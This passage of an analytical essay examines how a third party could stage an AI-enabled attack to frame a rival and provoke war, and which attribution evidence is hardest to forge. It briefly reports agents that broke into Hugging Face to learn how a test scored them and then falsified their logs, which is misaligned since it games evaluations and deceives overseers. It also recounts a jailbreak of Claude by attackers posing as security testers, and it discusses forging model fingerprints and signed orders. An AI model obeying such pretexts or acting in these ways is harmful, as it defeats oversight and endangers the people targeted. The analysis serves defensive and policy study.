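Suppose B will retaliate if it is more than 75 percent sure that A's drones carried out the raid, with or without orders. When forging rarely works, B is 93 percent sure and retaliates. When forging works 60 percent of the time and B knows it, B is only 69 percent sure and holds back. But if A's AI also has a record of misbehaving, B's confidence rises to 77 percent and it retaliates. This suggests that C would do best to frame a rival whose AI has already misbehaved in public.

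C does best if B underestimates its skill. If B thinks forging works one time in ten when it works six times in ten, C will usually succeed in planting the signature, and B will then be 93 percent sure of the wrong answer. This can't happen in the model, because its defender correctly anticipates how often impostors attack and how well they forge. In practice, a new method of forgery could give C this advantage until somebody exposed it.

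### When the impostor wants a war

The impostor in Proposition 6 wants to escape punishment and does not care whether anyone else is punished. C wants to escape punishment and also wants B to punish A.

Suppose one forgery leaves B 20 percent sure that C is guilty and 40 percent sure of each of A and D. A second leaves B 20 percent sure of C and 80 percent sure of A. A saboteur who only wants to hide is equally safe with either. But if C wants a war between A and B, and B must be 75 percent sure before it retaliates, only the second forgery can work, because it puts all the remaining suspicion on A.

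C should still prefer to frame a state that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because these traits make evidence against that state more convincing. But it should avoid a state that impostors have framed too often. A saboteur can keep imitating China as long as the United States does nothing, but a catalyst gains nothing from American inaction. C also needs a culprit that B is willing to strike, while a saboteur might frame a nuclear power that B would never attack. At the end of the Iranian example, Iran has stopped retaliating against anyone, so a catalyst cannot start a war, though saboteurs can attack freely.

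Baliga made the connection to catalytic war in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), where he said that anybody who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese. The formal result doesn't cover this motive, because no attacker in the model gains from another's punishment.

C's different aim matters most for what the model implies about retaliation. Baliga and colleagues also study a defender that can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, for instance through a military doctrine that penalises commanders who depart from it. Every attacker then attacks less often or equally often. The defender threatens more retaliation after some kinds of evidence, but not necessarily after all of them. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either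 moderate or strong evidence. With a commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, because the threat deters so many real attacks that moderate evidence is now more likely to be a false alarm.

The defender should also aim its extra threats at the states they are most likely to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it because the defender may use it instead of a stronger one.

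These threats work because the guilty party fears retaliation. If C expects B to blame A, a harsher threat against A does not deter C and may make the plan more attractive. In the invented gamble used earlier to illustrate Kobe's theory, C had a 20 percent chance of getting the war it wanted. If B had committed to attacking twice as often when it blamed A, that chance would have been 40 percent. Kellogg Insight warns that, when distrust of Russia is high, somebody could exploit a policy of automatic, overwhelming retaliation to start a conflict between the United States and Russia. Baliga advises reacting very strongly if the proof is good enough and backing off if the evidence is noisy. Following that advice would also frustrate a catalyst, unless the catalyst could forge the evidence that B trusts most.

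Even if B strikes A, the war C wants may not follow. Baliga and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about attribution could keep the conflict from escalating. If B retaliates secretly through A's computer networks, A may not know who attacked it and may not hit back, which would leave C with one act of retaliation rather than a war.

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, presents an older model that does include someone who wants a conflict. Two countries each choose between a hawkish and a dovish action without knowing how reluctant the other is to fight. A "provocateur" who wants one of them to be hawkish sends a message that both can see. The paper's real-life example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, which helped set off the second Palestinian uprising.

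The provocateur can succeed only if each side's aggression makes the other more inclined to be aggressive. This happens when a country loses more by being caught unprepared than it gains by catching its rival unprepared. In an invented example, a government loses 10 if it is dovish while its rival is hawkish, and gains 2 if it is hawkish while its rival is dovish. Being hawkish also subtracts 4 from its payoff in either case. The government will then turn hawkish once it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to do so. The provocation sets off something like the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. The two sides can't easily agree to ignore the provocateur, because each would like the other to stand down whatever it plans to do itself, and a leader who doesn't react may look weak.

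A provocateur who doesn't know how the governments will react has more to gain when tension is already high. In calm times the provocation may turn only the other country hawkish and leave the provocateur's own side exposed. C should therefore choose both a plausible culprit and a pair of rivals who already expect the worst of each other. But this provocateur only partly resembles C, because it acts in public, forges nothing and would rather one of the two countries stayed peaceful.

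*Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017) tested a similar situation in the laboratory. A third party with private information sent a public message to two players in a conflict. Hawkish messages made the players more likely to act hawkishly, and dovish messages made them less likely to. The senders did not use their messages strategically, and the players responded in much the same way whatever the sender's incentives were. If governments did the same, they would pay too little attention to who gains from a provocation. But a government with a wrecked radar has investigators and more reason than a laboratory subject to ask about motives.

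None of this tests the prediction about whom an impostor would frame. A later model by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, doesn't test it either, because it has only one attacker, so there is nobody to frame. The evidence for Proposition 6 is mainly cases chosen to illustrate it. The TV5Monde hackers and the hoax caller who threatened Pakistan also seem to fit, since both impersonated somebody their victim already had reason to fear. A proper test would also have to count the parties that each impostor could have imitated but didn't.

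## Which signatures of an AI attack are hardest to fake?

How much a piece of evidence should raise B's suspicion of A depends on how many times likelier A's own system is to leave it than an impostor is to be able to fake it. If all of A's drones carry its air force's markings, and nine impostors in ten could paint them on, finding the markings barely changes the odds. If half of A's attacks leave some other trace that only one impostor in a hundred could copy, finding that trace multiplies the odds that A was responsible, rather than an impostor, by fifty. Not finding it only about doubles the odds of an impostor, because half of A's own attacks don't leave it.

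The second chance depends on who the impostor is and what it expects B to check. A foreign intelligence service can copy things that an armed group can't. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Olympics forged a hidden file header because they expected an expert to look there. B can keep some of its tests secret, which makes them harder to prepare for, but then it can't use the results to convince its allies.

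### Claims, style and tools

The weakest evidence is anything a forger can produce at a desk, such as a claim of responsibility or a voice recording. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility for the September 2019 drone and cruise missile attack on two Saudi oil facilities, but United Nations investigators later concluded that the Houthis had not launched it. Recordings used to be harder to fake than claims, but AI can now imitate a voice from a short sample.

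Hackers' languages, habits and tools are not much harder to fake. Maurer notes that an impostor can buy malicious software from criminals, or reuse a state's software after security researchers have caught and analysed it. AI also makes hackers harder to tell apart. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that if Russian and Chinese hackers have the same AI write an attack script, the script does little to distinguish them.

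Spotting a forgery doesn't clear A. Maurer thinks a state might deliberately stage a poor false flag as a signal to the few governments able to recognise it. If A really had attacked B, it could similarly add a few clumsy mistakes so that B's analysts would think somebody was framing A.

### An American model with a Chinese operator

In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, an American model, to automate most of its hacking. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group persuaded Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Most of its other tools were open-source programs that ordinary security testers use.

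A victim that proved Claude was used to break in would have traced the attack to an American company that had nothing to do with planning it. Anthropic could see which accounts had given the instructions, and it spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. But it can see only how people use its own models. Its report doesn't include the evidence linking the accounts to China, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's attribution.

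A military model that only A possesses would be better evidence than a commercial one that anybody can rent, provided B can recognise it. Language models have habits of wording that a trained classifier can detect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites classifiers that identified which of five models had written a full chat response 97 percent of the time. It also cites a method that identifies 42 model versions by sending them eight specially designed queries, but B couldn't use that method on a drone that has crashed and burned. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists ordinary changes that can also spoil the comparison, including randomness in word choice, different operating instructions and gradual changes in the model.

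An impostor can imitate these habits too. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite one model's summaries to resemble another's. They tested every combination of real and framed author among Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. The rewriting model had no access to the classifiers used to test it. Across four kinds of text, these classifiers attributed the rewritten summaries to the framed model 60.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.1 percent for the best earlier method. On news articles the figure was 70.2 percent.

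A test that is accurate on unaltered text can still be nearly useless against a forger. The same classifiers correctly attributed 85.9 percent of unaltered summaries. If their mistakes were spread evenly, they would attribute a summary to any particular wrong model 4.7 percent of the time, so an attribution to GPT would multiply the odds that GPT wrote the summary by about 18 (85.9 ÷ 4.7). But they attributed 60.8 percent of the rewriting model's forgeries to GPT. If the alternative is a forger with that model, the attribution multiplies the odds by only 1.4 (85.9 ÷ 60.8).

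The experiment covered summaries, and attack code may be easier or harder to disguise. Fraud gives people a commercial reason to improve methods of disguise. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) is about AI services that could spoof a fingerprint to charge customers for a premium model while giving them a free one. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), an adversary can completely evade most existing fingerprinting schemes, which developers use to prove a model is theirs, so B's failure to find a fingerprint of A's model does little to clear A.

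A watermark is a pattern that a developer adds to a model's text, usually by slightly changing how the model chooses words, so that somebody with a secret key can detect it later. Yuan and colleagues note that researchers distinguish between removing a watermark and spoofing one, which means making other text appear to have it. But C may not need to spoof a watermark, because if it can rent or steal the watermarked model, all the text it generates with that model will have a genuine one.

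### Wreckage, parts and servers

Forging hardware takes money, equipment and somewhere to work, because a fake drone has to fly. C could capture some of A's drones, buy captured ones, or build copies.

Investigators trace a weapon from its serial numbers, its batch marks and the design of its parts. They ask the manufacturer who bought it, then ask each buyer what happened to it, until the records run out. That gives them the last recorded owner, who may since have lost it, sold it or given it away. If the wreckage at B's radar came from drones that A bought in 2024, B knows that A had them then, but not who launched them.

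Tracing can still expose an impostor. Suppose A reported in January that it had lost those drones in a storm, and one of them contains a battery made in March. Someone installed that battery after the reported loss, and B can ask who bought the batch it came from. A part's country of origin is much weaker evidence. Investigators have repeatedly found American-made electronics in Iranian and Russian drones without concluding that the United States sent them.

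If a drone's computer survives the crash with its AI model intact, which it may, B could examine the model directly. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* describes methods that compare two models' internal numbers, or how their inner layers respond to the same input. B would need a copy of A's model to compare against, either from A or from a spy. A match would show that the drone was running A's software, but a drone that someone else had captured from A would match too.

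Servers resemble hardware in this respect. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists the location and ownership of the computers used in an attack among the clues likely to survive even if an AI carries out the whole operation. C can rent a server in A's territory or break into one, but it may leave a payment or login record behind. Reply times also limit how far away a computer can be, because an attacker can delay its replies but can't make them travel faster than light. If a controller answers a drone within five milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometres away, though the person using it may be anywhere.

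### Launch points, computing power and behavior

To fake a launch point, C has to put a launcher where A might have put one, without anyone seeing it arrive. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a large missile as it takes off, and its path after that is fairly predictable. A small drone is harder to trace because it gives off little heat and can turn in flight. In the invented raid, B knows only that the drones came from the direction of A's coast. C could have launched them from a ship and sent them round to approach from that direction. If a neutral country's radar tracked them leaving the ship, A would have excellent evidence in its favour.

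The Saudi case shows how much evidence of range and direction can add to wreckage. Saudi officials displayed debris that they identified as Iranian, but the Houthis were known to use Iranian designs, so the debris was consistent with their claim of responsibility. United Nations investigators doubted that the weapons could have flown far enough from Houthi territory, and noted that they had approached from the north, although Yemen is to the south. These findings made the Houthi claim very hard to believe, but didn't establish where the weapons were launched or who gave the order.

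A launch from inside A's territory would be stronger evidence against A, but no longer conclusive. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in on lorries. C could likewise smuggle drones into A by lorry and launch them from there. This would be much riskier for C than launching from the open sea, because A's police might find the lorry.

Heavy use of computing power is also difficult to fake, at least for a forger with little money. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that the most capable AI runs in large data centres that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. An attacker that keeps hundreds of advanced agents working for weeks must own a data centre or rent capacity in one, and a provider can log what its customers do. This narrows the suspects to those with money or access, but it doesn't identify the attacker,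 since the Chinese group ran its campaign on a model that Anthropic provided. The evidence will also become less useful if capable models become small enough to run anywhere, and some attacks, such as a raid by a dozen drones, already need little computing power.

Behavior over a long period is harder to copy than behavior on one night. B may have watched A's drones on radar for years and learned their usual spacing, how they respond to strong winds and what they do when they lose contact with their base. C would have to study A's fleet for about as long and then reproduce all of that behavior. C could learn a known hacking group's habits from a published profile, but it can't learn B's observations that way if B has never published them.

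However, C is pretending that A's AI went rogue, so B expects the drones to depart from A's usual patterns. Those departures are therefore weaker evidence of forgery than they would be if the drones were supposed to be obeying orders. To catch C, B needs to know how A's drones behave when they fail, which it may have seen only once or twice. A legitimate software update can also change the fleet's behaviour overnight, so even A's own drones may not match B's records.

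Intelligence that B collects from inside A is hard for C to fake. B can't use messages sent before the raid to tell a rogue AI from an impostor, but messages sent in the hours afterward might help. An impostor looks much more likely if A's officers privately report that every drone is in its hangar, and a malfunction looks much more likely if they are frantically trying to recall a squadron. To fake these conversations, C would have to know which of A's lines B listens to and imitate people whose voices B's analysts have heard for years. A's officers could still be mistaken, as OpenAI was when it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, or they could be acting if they know that B is listening.

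### Secret weights and command keys

Some evidence depends on a secret, so a forger has to steal the secret or work it out. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a case in the mathematics of language models. Before choosing each word, a model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores from an internal list of d numbers, which it first rescales to a fixed length. If x is the rescaled list, with length 1, then in slightly simplified form the scores are

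z = W(γx + β)

where W, γ and β are fixed parts of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. All possible lists of length 1 form a sphere in d dimensions, and the formula stretches, turns and shifts that sphere into an ellipse. Each model has its own ellipse. Somebody who knows W, γ and β can work backwards from z to x and check whether its length is 1.

In tests on several open models, the true source fitted the scores several orders of magnitude better than any other model. The method could even distinguish a model from a slightly earlier version of itself. The ellipse can be detected from the scores for a single word, whereas a watermark takes many words to detect.

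Without the weights, a forger has to reconstruct the ellipse from the model's outputs, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of d. Finlayson and colleagues did it for a tiny model with d = 64. At d = 4,096, which is 64 times as large, the calculation would take about 69 billion (64⁶) times as long. The researchers know of no faster method but can't rule one out.

This method probably wouldn't help B with the radar. It needs the scores, which a computer may record but nobody can recover from a finished text or a flight path. B also needs A's ellipse to check the scores, and anyone who has the ellipse can make up scores that fit it, so A could accuse B of faking them. If C has A's weights, its copy of the model will produce genuine scores. C might get the weights from a single lost drone if A did not encrypt them.

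When A digitally signs an order with a private key, anybody with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. If A's drones obey only signed orders and a drone's memory contains a signed order, somebody with A's private key probably gave it. A forger has to steal the key, bribe somebody who has it, or solve a mathematical problem that experts consider too hard.

AI has made the last of these less safe to assume. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in production. But *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that it took only a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, and that anyone could verify it by checking that the code recovers keys and signs chosen messages. If C could recover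 the signing keys for A's command system, it could sign an order that A's drones would accept as A's.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in cryptographic algorithms that people rely on for internet security (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers do not have them. The companies are keeping their methods secret and did not name the algorithms. Two days before the statement, Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

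Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms these are. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite said on 3 December that nothing public favoured one explanation over another. But Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the US National Security Agency's advice of 2 December that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. People use these curves for signatures as well as secrecy. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, drew a similar conclusion from the advice and changes to web browsers, but could not tell how expensive an attack would be.

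The advice does not describe any algorithm as broken. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that some of the methods operators were advised to remove are widely used to sign software, but that none is approved for American national security systems. American command keys may therefore be safe from this discovery, but other countries' forces and commercial drones may not be.

Military equipment also lasts a long time. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. That leaves the equipment already in service, some of which its owners can't update. Garrett points out that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only two older signature methods, one of which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. Valsorda notes that authentication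 is secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. A drone that accepts both old and new keys will still obey an order forged with an old one.

C may be able to forge a signed order without new mathematics, by extracting the key from a captured chip or bribing an officer. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. The value of a signed order as evidence depends on the cheapest way to forge it, which may well be one of these two.

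B's investigators now have to allow for an attack they can't assess. Suppose A's system leaves a valid signature 90 percent of the time. Finding one multiplied the odds that A was responsible by 90 when B thought an impostor could forge it 1 percent of the time, but multiplies them by only 9 if B now thinks the chance could be 10 percent. A guilty government could exploit this doubt by claiming that somebody forged its orders. Old records lose value too, because a forger who breaks a signature method can backdate documents. A signed flight log from 2025 remains good evidence only if an independent party kept a copy from before the method became vulnerable.

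A forged signature also doesn't suit every plan. If C wants the raid to look like a malfunction, B must not find an order signed by A's air force, because that would make the raid look deliberate.

### Agreement among independent sources

Suppose C has a 20 percent chance of successfully faking each of the wreckage, the radar track and the private reaction of A's officers. If these are independent, its chance of faking all three is 0.8 percent. C also has to make the fakes consistent with each other and with other evidence. The Olympic hackers copied the header perfectly, but it didn't fit the program it was attached to. A false radar track has to match the fuel in the wreckage, the weather that night and anything a passing ship saw.

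This calculation holds only if the sources are independent. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that C has broken into the office where B stores all its evidence and can alter everything at once. C's overall chance of success is then about 6 percent, nearly all of it from the break-in. Adding a fourth source to the same office would hardly help, so B would do better to ask a neutral country for its own radar recording.

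Reports can also look independent when they aren't. Maurer observed that very few states can attribute a cyberattack with high confidence, so B may rely on a friendly government for much of its information. Three reports from that government count as one source if they all come from the same intercepted call. The friendly government may even be C, which could stage the raid and then offer B secret intelligence that seems to confirm A's guilt.

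AI may help B combine its sources. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that AI could search more data from more complex sources and build a case in less than the months or years it often takes now. That would help most when B has many sources that C could not have known about in advance.

### When A's own drones did it

Most of the strongest evidence is strong because normally only A could produce it. If C has manipulated A's real drones, the evidence really does come from A, and B confidently draws the wrong conclusion from it.

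| Evidence | What an impostor would need | If C manipulated A's real system |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, recordings, language and coding style | Samples to copy and an AI model | Still weak |
| Use of a commercial AI model | An account | Still weak |
| Hardware and components | Captured, bought or copied equipment | Genuine but misleading |
| Servers and network routes | Rented or hacked computers | Misleading if commands passed through A's network |
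| Launch point | A launcher in the right place that nobody notices | Genuine but misleading |
| Secret model weights | Theft, perhaps from a captured drone | Genuine but misleading |
| Signed orders | A stolen key or a mathematical attack | Misleading if C used A's command system |
| Heavy computing | A data centre or a large account | Misleading if A's computers did the work |
| Long-run behavior | Years of observation | Mostly genuine, so misleading |
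| Intelligence from inside A | Control of channels that B secretly monitors | Still useful, as A's surprise is real |

B then has to look for signs of how C got in. If C altered the drones' software, the copy in the wreckage should differ from A's master copy, unless C altered the master copy too. Other drones in A's hangars may contain the same change. If C used a stolen or forged key, the drones may have logged an order that A's headquarters has no record of sending.

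C could also leave the software alone and feed the drones false information, such as a fake satellite navigation signal that makes B's radar appear to be somewhere else. The drones would then be working as A designed them, so A's engineers would find nothing wrong. The best evidence might come from outsiders, such as nearby fishing boats that also recorded impossible positions that night. Those records would give B reason to suspect a false signal, though B still wouldn't know who sent it.

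Evidence about C itself holds up whichever method C chose. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists motives and leaders' communications among the clues an AI can't erase. A message in which C's officers discuss the raid would clear A even if every piece of wreckage was genuine. But B has to be listening to C to intercept such a message, and it may have little reason to listen before the raid.

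### Signs that nobody gave the order

The Claude campaign of 2025 also gives some evidence of what an AI attack looks like when people are in charge. At the campaign's peak, the AI made several requests a second, which a person typing instructions could not have done. But people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results before approving the attack. An operator also approved what to steal.

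Machine speed shows that a machine did the work, but it is weak evidence of who wanted it done. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. A victim might recognise such errors as typical of an AI, but they are equally uninformative on this point, because Claude made them while following orders.

Pauses are more useful, because if an attack stops before each major step and resumes a few minutes later, somebody is probably approving it. The absence of pauses is weaker evidence of a rogue AI, because a commander can approve everything in advance, and C could also leave the pauses out.

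A better sign would be a link between the attack and the AI's assigned task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test was scoring them, which explains their otherwise odd choice of target. If A's drones had orders to find and destroy practice targets that emit radar signals, they could plausibly have attacked B's radar by mistake. If the AI's reasoning was recorded, it might show the mistake step by step. C would have trouble inventing such a link unless it knew A's training schedule.

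A holds nearly all of this evidence and the means of testing it. A's engineers could load the same software into a simulator, recreate the conditions of that night and see whether the drones attack again. If they do, B has good reason to believe in a malfunction. If they don't, B has only weak evidence against one, because a fault that occurs once in a thousand flights has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a hundred simulated flights.

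## Does this deception become easier once AI operates forces?

As armed forces use AI for more of their watching, analysing and shooting, C gets new ways to deceive B, but B also gets new ways to catch it. Who gains more depends mostly on how long B waits before it acts, because A's engineers might need days to recreate a malfunction in a simulator, while some of B's weapons may respond to an attack within seconds.

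### Johnson's argument

Many Cold War strategists thought a third party would need a nuclear weapon to start a nuclear war. In his 2021 article on catalytic war, Johnson argued that provoking two nuclear powers into war with each other was becoming "a more accessible and plausible alternative" to getting a bomb. The third party would attack the information that leaders rely on, and AI would make this easier.

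Leaders already receive more information than they can check. Johnson mentions in a Modern War Institute article that the US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by data from its own sensors. The US Air Force complains that data keeps arriving in larger amounts, faster and in more formats, and that much of it is worthless. AI can search this data, but someone still has to judge whether a particular report is genuine. Johnson thinks that people with too much information and too little time make quick, intuitive judgements and tend to see what they expect. If B's leaders already expect A to attack, they may not examine a forged attack closely.

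Leaders may also have less time to investigate an attack. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, writes that they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. New gliding missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten. Singer adds that hurried leaders often settle on the first idea somebody proposes. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and the government had time to drop them.

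Johnson also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without understanding its limits. If C can get false data into the system B uses to analyse intelligence, B's leaders will receive the resulting conclusion as the work of their own intelligence service.

Finally, AI makes fabrications more convincing. Johnson's real examples are fairly crude. In 2014, people in a Louisiana parish received false text messages about toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical factory, and fake news sites spread the story. In 2017, a fake video on Russian social media showed an American bomber accidentally dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Neither led to a military crisis. But Johnson cites research suggesting that people accept a fake because it fits what they already believe, even when they could easily disprove it.

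Johnson developed the argument in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), which opens with a fictional war between China and the United States in June 2025. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Arms Control Today's review of the book, describes the war as killing millions of people in under two hours and leaving nobody on either side able to explain exactly what happened. One consequence for catalytic war, according to the review, is that a state or group without nuclear weapons could use AI to exploit the arsenals of states that have them. Johnson also calls AI a "double-edged sword" because it could strengthen nuclear command systems while giving attackers more ways to interfere with them.

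No such war broke out in June 2025, and Johnson has no real case of a third party using AI to start one. He shows how it could happen, but not how likely it is. According to the 2021 article, the danger is greatest when leaders are irrational or nearly so. Kahn and Schelling, who doubted that catalytic war was likely, mostly had in mind governments that would weigh the consequences.

### Where Johnson's scenarios depend on haste

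In one of Johnson's three scenarios for the Modern War Institute, an armed group attacks the computer systems of two rivals and makes each blame the other. One rival thinks a larger attack is coming and strikes first. The other sees the strike as unprovoked aggression, and they are at war. The damage to the computers does not require an immediate military response, so the war depends on the first country's fear of what will happen next. Johnson assumes that leaders in a crisis would expect the worst and investigate less carefully. If the first country had forces that could survive an attack, as Schelling recommended, it could spend more time finding out who was responsible.

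In another scenario, someone floods social media with false satellite images, maps and 3D models of a state's mobile nuclear missile launchers on the move. The rival state can't tell whether the material is genuine. Its generals press for a decision, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike. This deception should be the easiest of the three to expose, because if the rival waited, it could probably use its own satellites to check again whether the launchers had left their base. Johnson accepts that AI tools might identify the forgery in time, or that the two governments might clear it up privately.

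In the remaining scenario, the hackers leak the fake video of commanders plotting a first strike into the target's AI-assisted intelligence system, so journalists and the public may never get a chance to debunk it. The target rushes to attack without checking whether the meeting took place, and the accused state quickly hits back because it fears losing its leaders and any advantage from moving first. Because the accused state is responding to a real attack, exposing the video at that point would only explain why it was attacked.

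In all three scenarios, a country attacks because it thinks its rival is planning to attack. None involves a supposed malfunction, and blaming a rogue AI instead of the rival would work poorly in them, because one faulty drone doesn't suggest a planned attack. To create the same urgency with a staged malfunction, C would have to convince B that the rest of A's machines were about to malfunction in the same way.

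### What changes when machines do the fighting

Everyone who takes part in an attack can make a mistake that reveals who is behind it. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the less people do in a cyberattack, the fewer clues connect them to it. The same should be true of drones. A remote pilot needs a radio link, which B might intercept, but a drone that finds its own way can fly without one. Lohn also thinks states could place AI agents around the world and use them as they now use criminal proxies, with little to connect the agents to the people who sent them.

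If many countries use similar AI, its behavior reveals less about who is using it. In *Synthetic APTs*, one model imitated five hacking groups. In eight of its ten attacks on a simulated company, it turned the defenders' management software into a channel for its commands, although none of the groups' profiles mentioned this technique. An investigator who recognised the technique might identify the model, but not which of its users was responsible.

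C could also use shared software to learn how A's drones behave when they fail, which A keeps secret. If A and C buy their navigation software from the same company, C can test its own drones until they fail and then copy that behavior.

C might even be able to test B's reaction in advance. Lohn suggests that an attacker hoping to avoid a serious response could obtain an AI system like the one advising its victim and see what it recommends. C could instead adjust its plan until the system recommended retaliation. Its predictions would be rough, because AI advice is inconsistent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models each question five times. On the questions about nuclear escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. But C could ask about each version of the raid a thousand times and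 see which one most often led the system to recommend retaliation.

A may take even longer than OpenAI did to learn what its own machines have done, because it has to wait for its drones to land and can't recover the records of any that sank. The more decisions the drones make for themselves, the less A's officers can say about that night without those records.

Some of B's systems might respond before anyone has established who attacked. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines a Taiwanese patrol boat colliding with an unmanned Chinese vessel. China's AI treats the collision as a provocation and recommends sending drones and preparing missile defences. Taiwan's AI responds by deploying coastal missiles, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In a second scenario, China is invading Taiwan when the AI on an American ship mistakes a group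 of reconnaissance drones for an attack and destroys them. China's AI recommends a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the people in charge fully understand the situation.

Nobody starts the nuclear exchange in either story on purpose, but C could try to arrange the incident that sets it off. Automatic responses would also let C carry out a double-sided attack by striking only one rival. C could attack B's radar and let B's automated weapons fire at A's nearest patrol ship. A would then have a real grievance and genuine evidence against B.

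The deception works only if B has automated retaliation as well as defence. B's guns can shoot down incoming drones regardless of who sent them, but firing at A's ship in effect attributes the attack to A. Defence and retaliation may be hard to keep separate at sea, where an automated system might treat the ship as the source of the drones.

Governments have reasons to automate retaliation anyway. A survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggests that nuclear threats may be more believable if an automated system backs them, because people then have less chance to change their minds. Lohn warns that governments may give AI authority even if it isn't reliable enough, because it is fast or because there are too many agents to supervise. He adds that an attacker who can trick a victim's defensive agents into doing damage may not have to do any directly.

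It is less clear whether a war between machines would be easier to start. Generous and colleagues suggest that governments might fight more readily if few or no people would die. But a raid that kills nobody gives B less reason to be angry, so C might have to attack something more valuable than an unstaffed radar.

### What the investigator gains

Machines can leave better records than people, who may forget what happened or lie about it. A drone can store what its sensors detected, which target it selected and when. No army could question its soldiers as thoroughly as Anthropic searched its models' transcripts. If A's drones stayed in their hangars, their records should show it, and so should their battery charge or fuel levels.

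B has to trust those records, though, and A or even the drones could have falsified them, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face case did with theirs. Changing one drone's log would not deceive B for long, because the altered log would have to match the other drones' logs, the maintenance records and whatever B's radar had detected.

AI could also make the investigation faster. Researchers have already built *AURA* (2025), a system in which several AI agents work together to attribute cyberattacks. Software can compare far more evidence than a human team can and look for mismatches. Kaspersky published its proof of the forged Olympic file header 27 days after the attack. An AI agent could probably find such a mismatch in a few hours if it was looking for one.

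Lohn points out that a slow investigation gives public outrage time to fade and can make suspects harder to punish. For B, though, the main benefit of a faster answer would be that it could clear A while B's public was still demanding revenge.

A fast answer can also be wrong. *Synthetic APTs* cites work by Mezzi and colleagues in which language models attributed attacks inconsistently and overconfidently, especially when they had few labelled examples. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a language model can't determine on its own what is true or detect that it is missing something important. If C has tampered with the data, a faster system may only lead B to the wrong conclusion sooner.

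If B recovers a working copy of the AI that attacked it, it can run the copy under different conditions to see what makes it attack. Lohn thinks such tests might reveal more about an attacker's intentions than ordinary malware does. For example, if the copy attacks radars only after receiving a particular command, a malfunction is an unlikely explanation. The tests would be less useful before an attack, because the owner of a harmless agent could update it at any time.

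AI also leaves many of the older clues in place, including C's motive, spending and internal messages. Lohn notes that the computers used to command an attack can reveal who launched it only if the agents are still taking orders. C could remove that clue by letting its drones fly entirely on their own, but then it could not correct them or call them back. A real malfunction could therefore ruin the raid, which has to look like a particular kind of malfunction.

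Lohn calls AI's effect on attribution unclear and his own assessments preliminary. He gives plausible reasons why AI could help attackers and why it could help investigators, but hardly anyone has measured how large these effects are.

### Who makes the nuclear decision?

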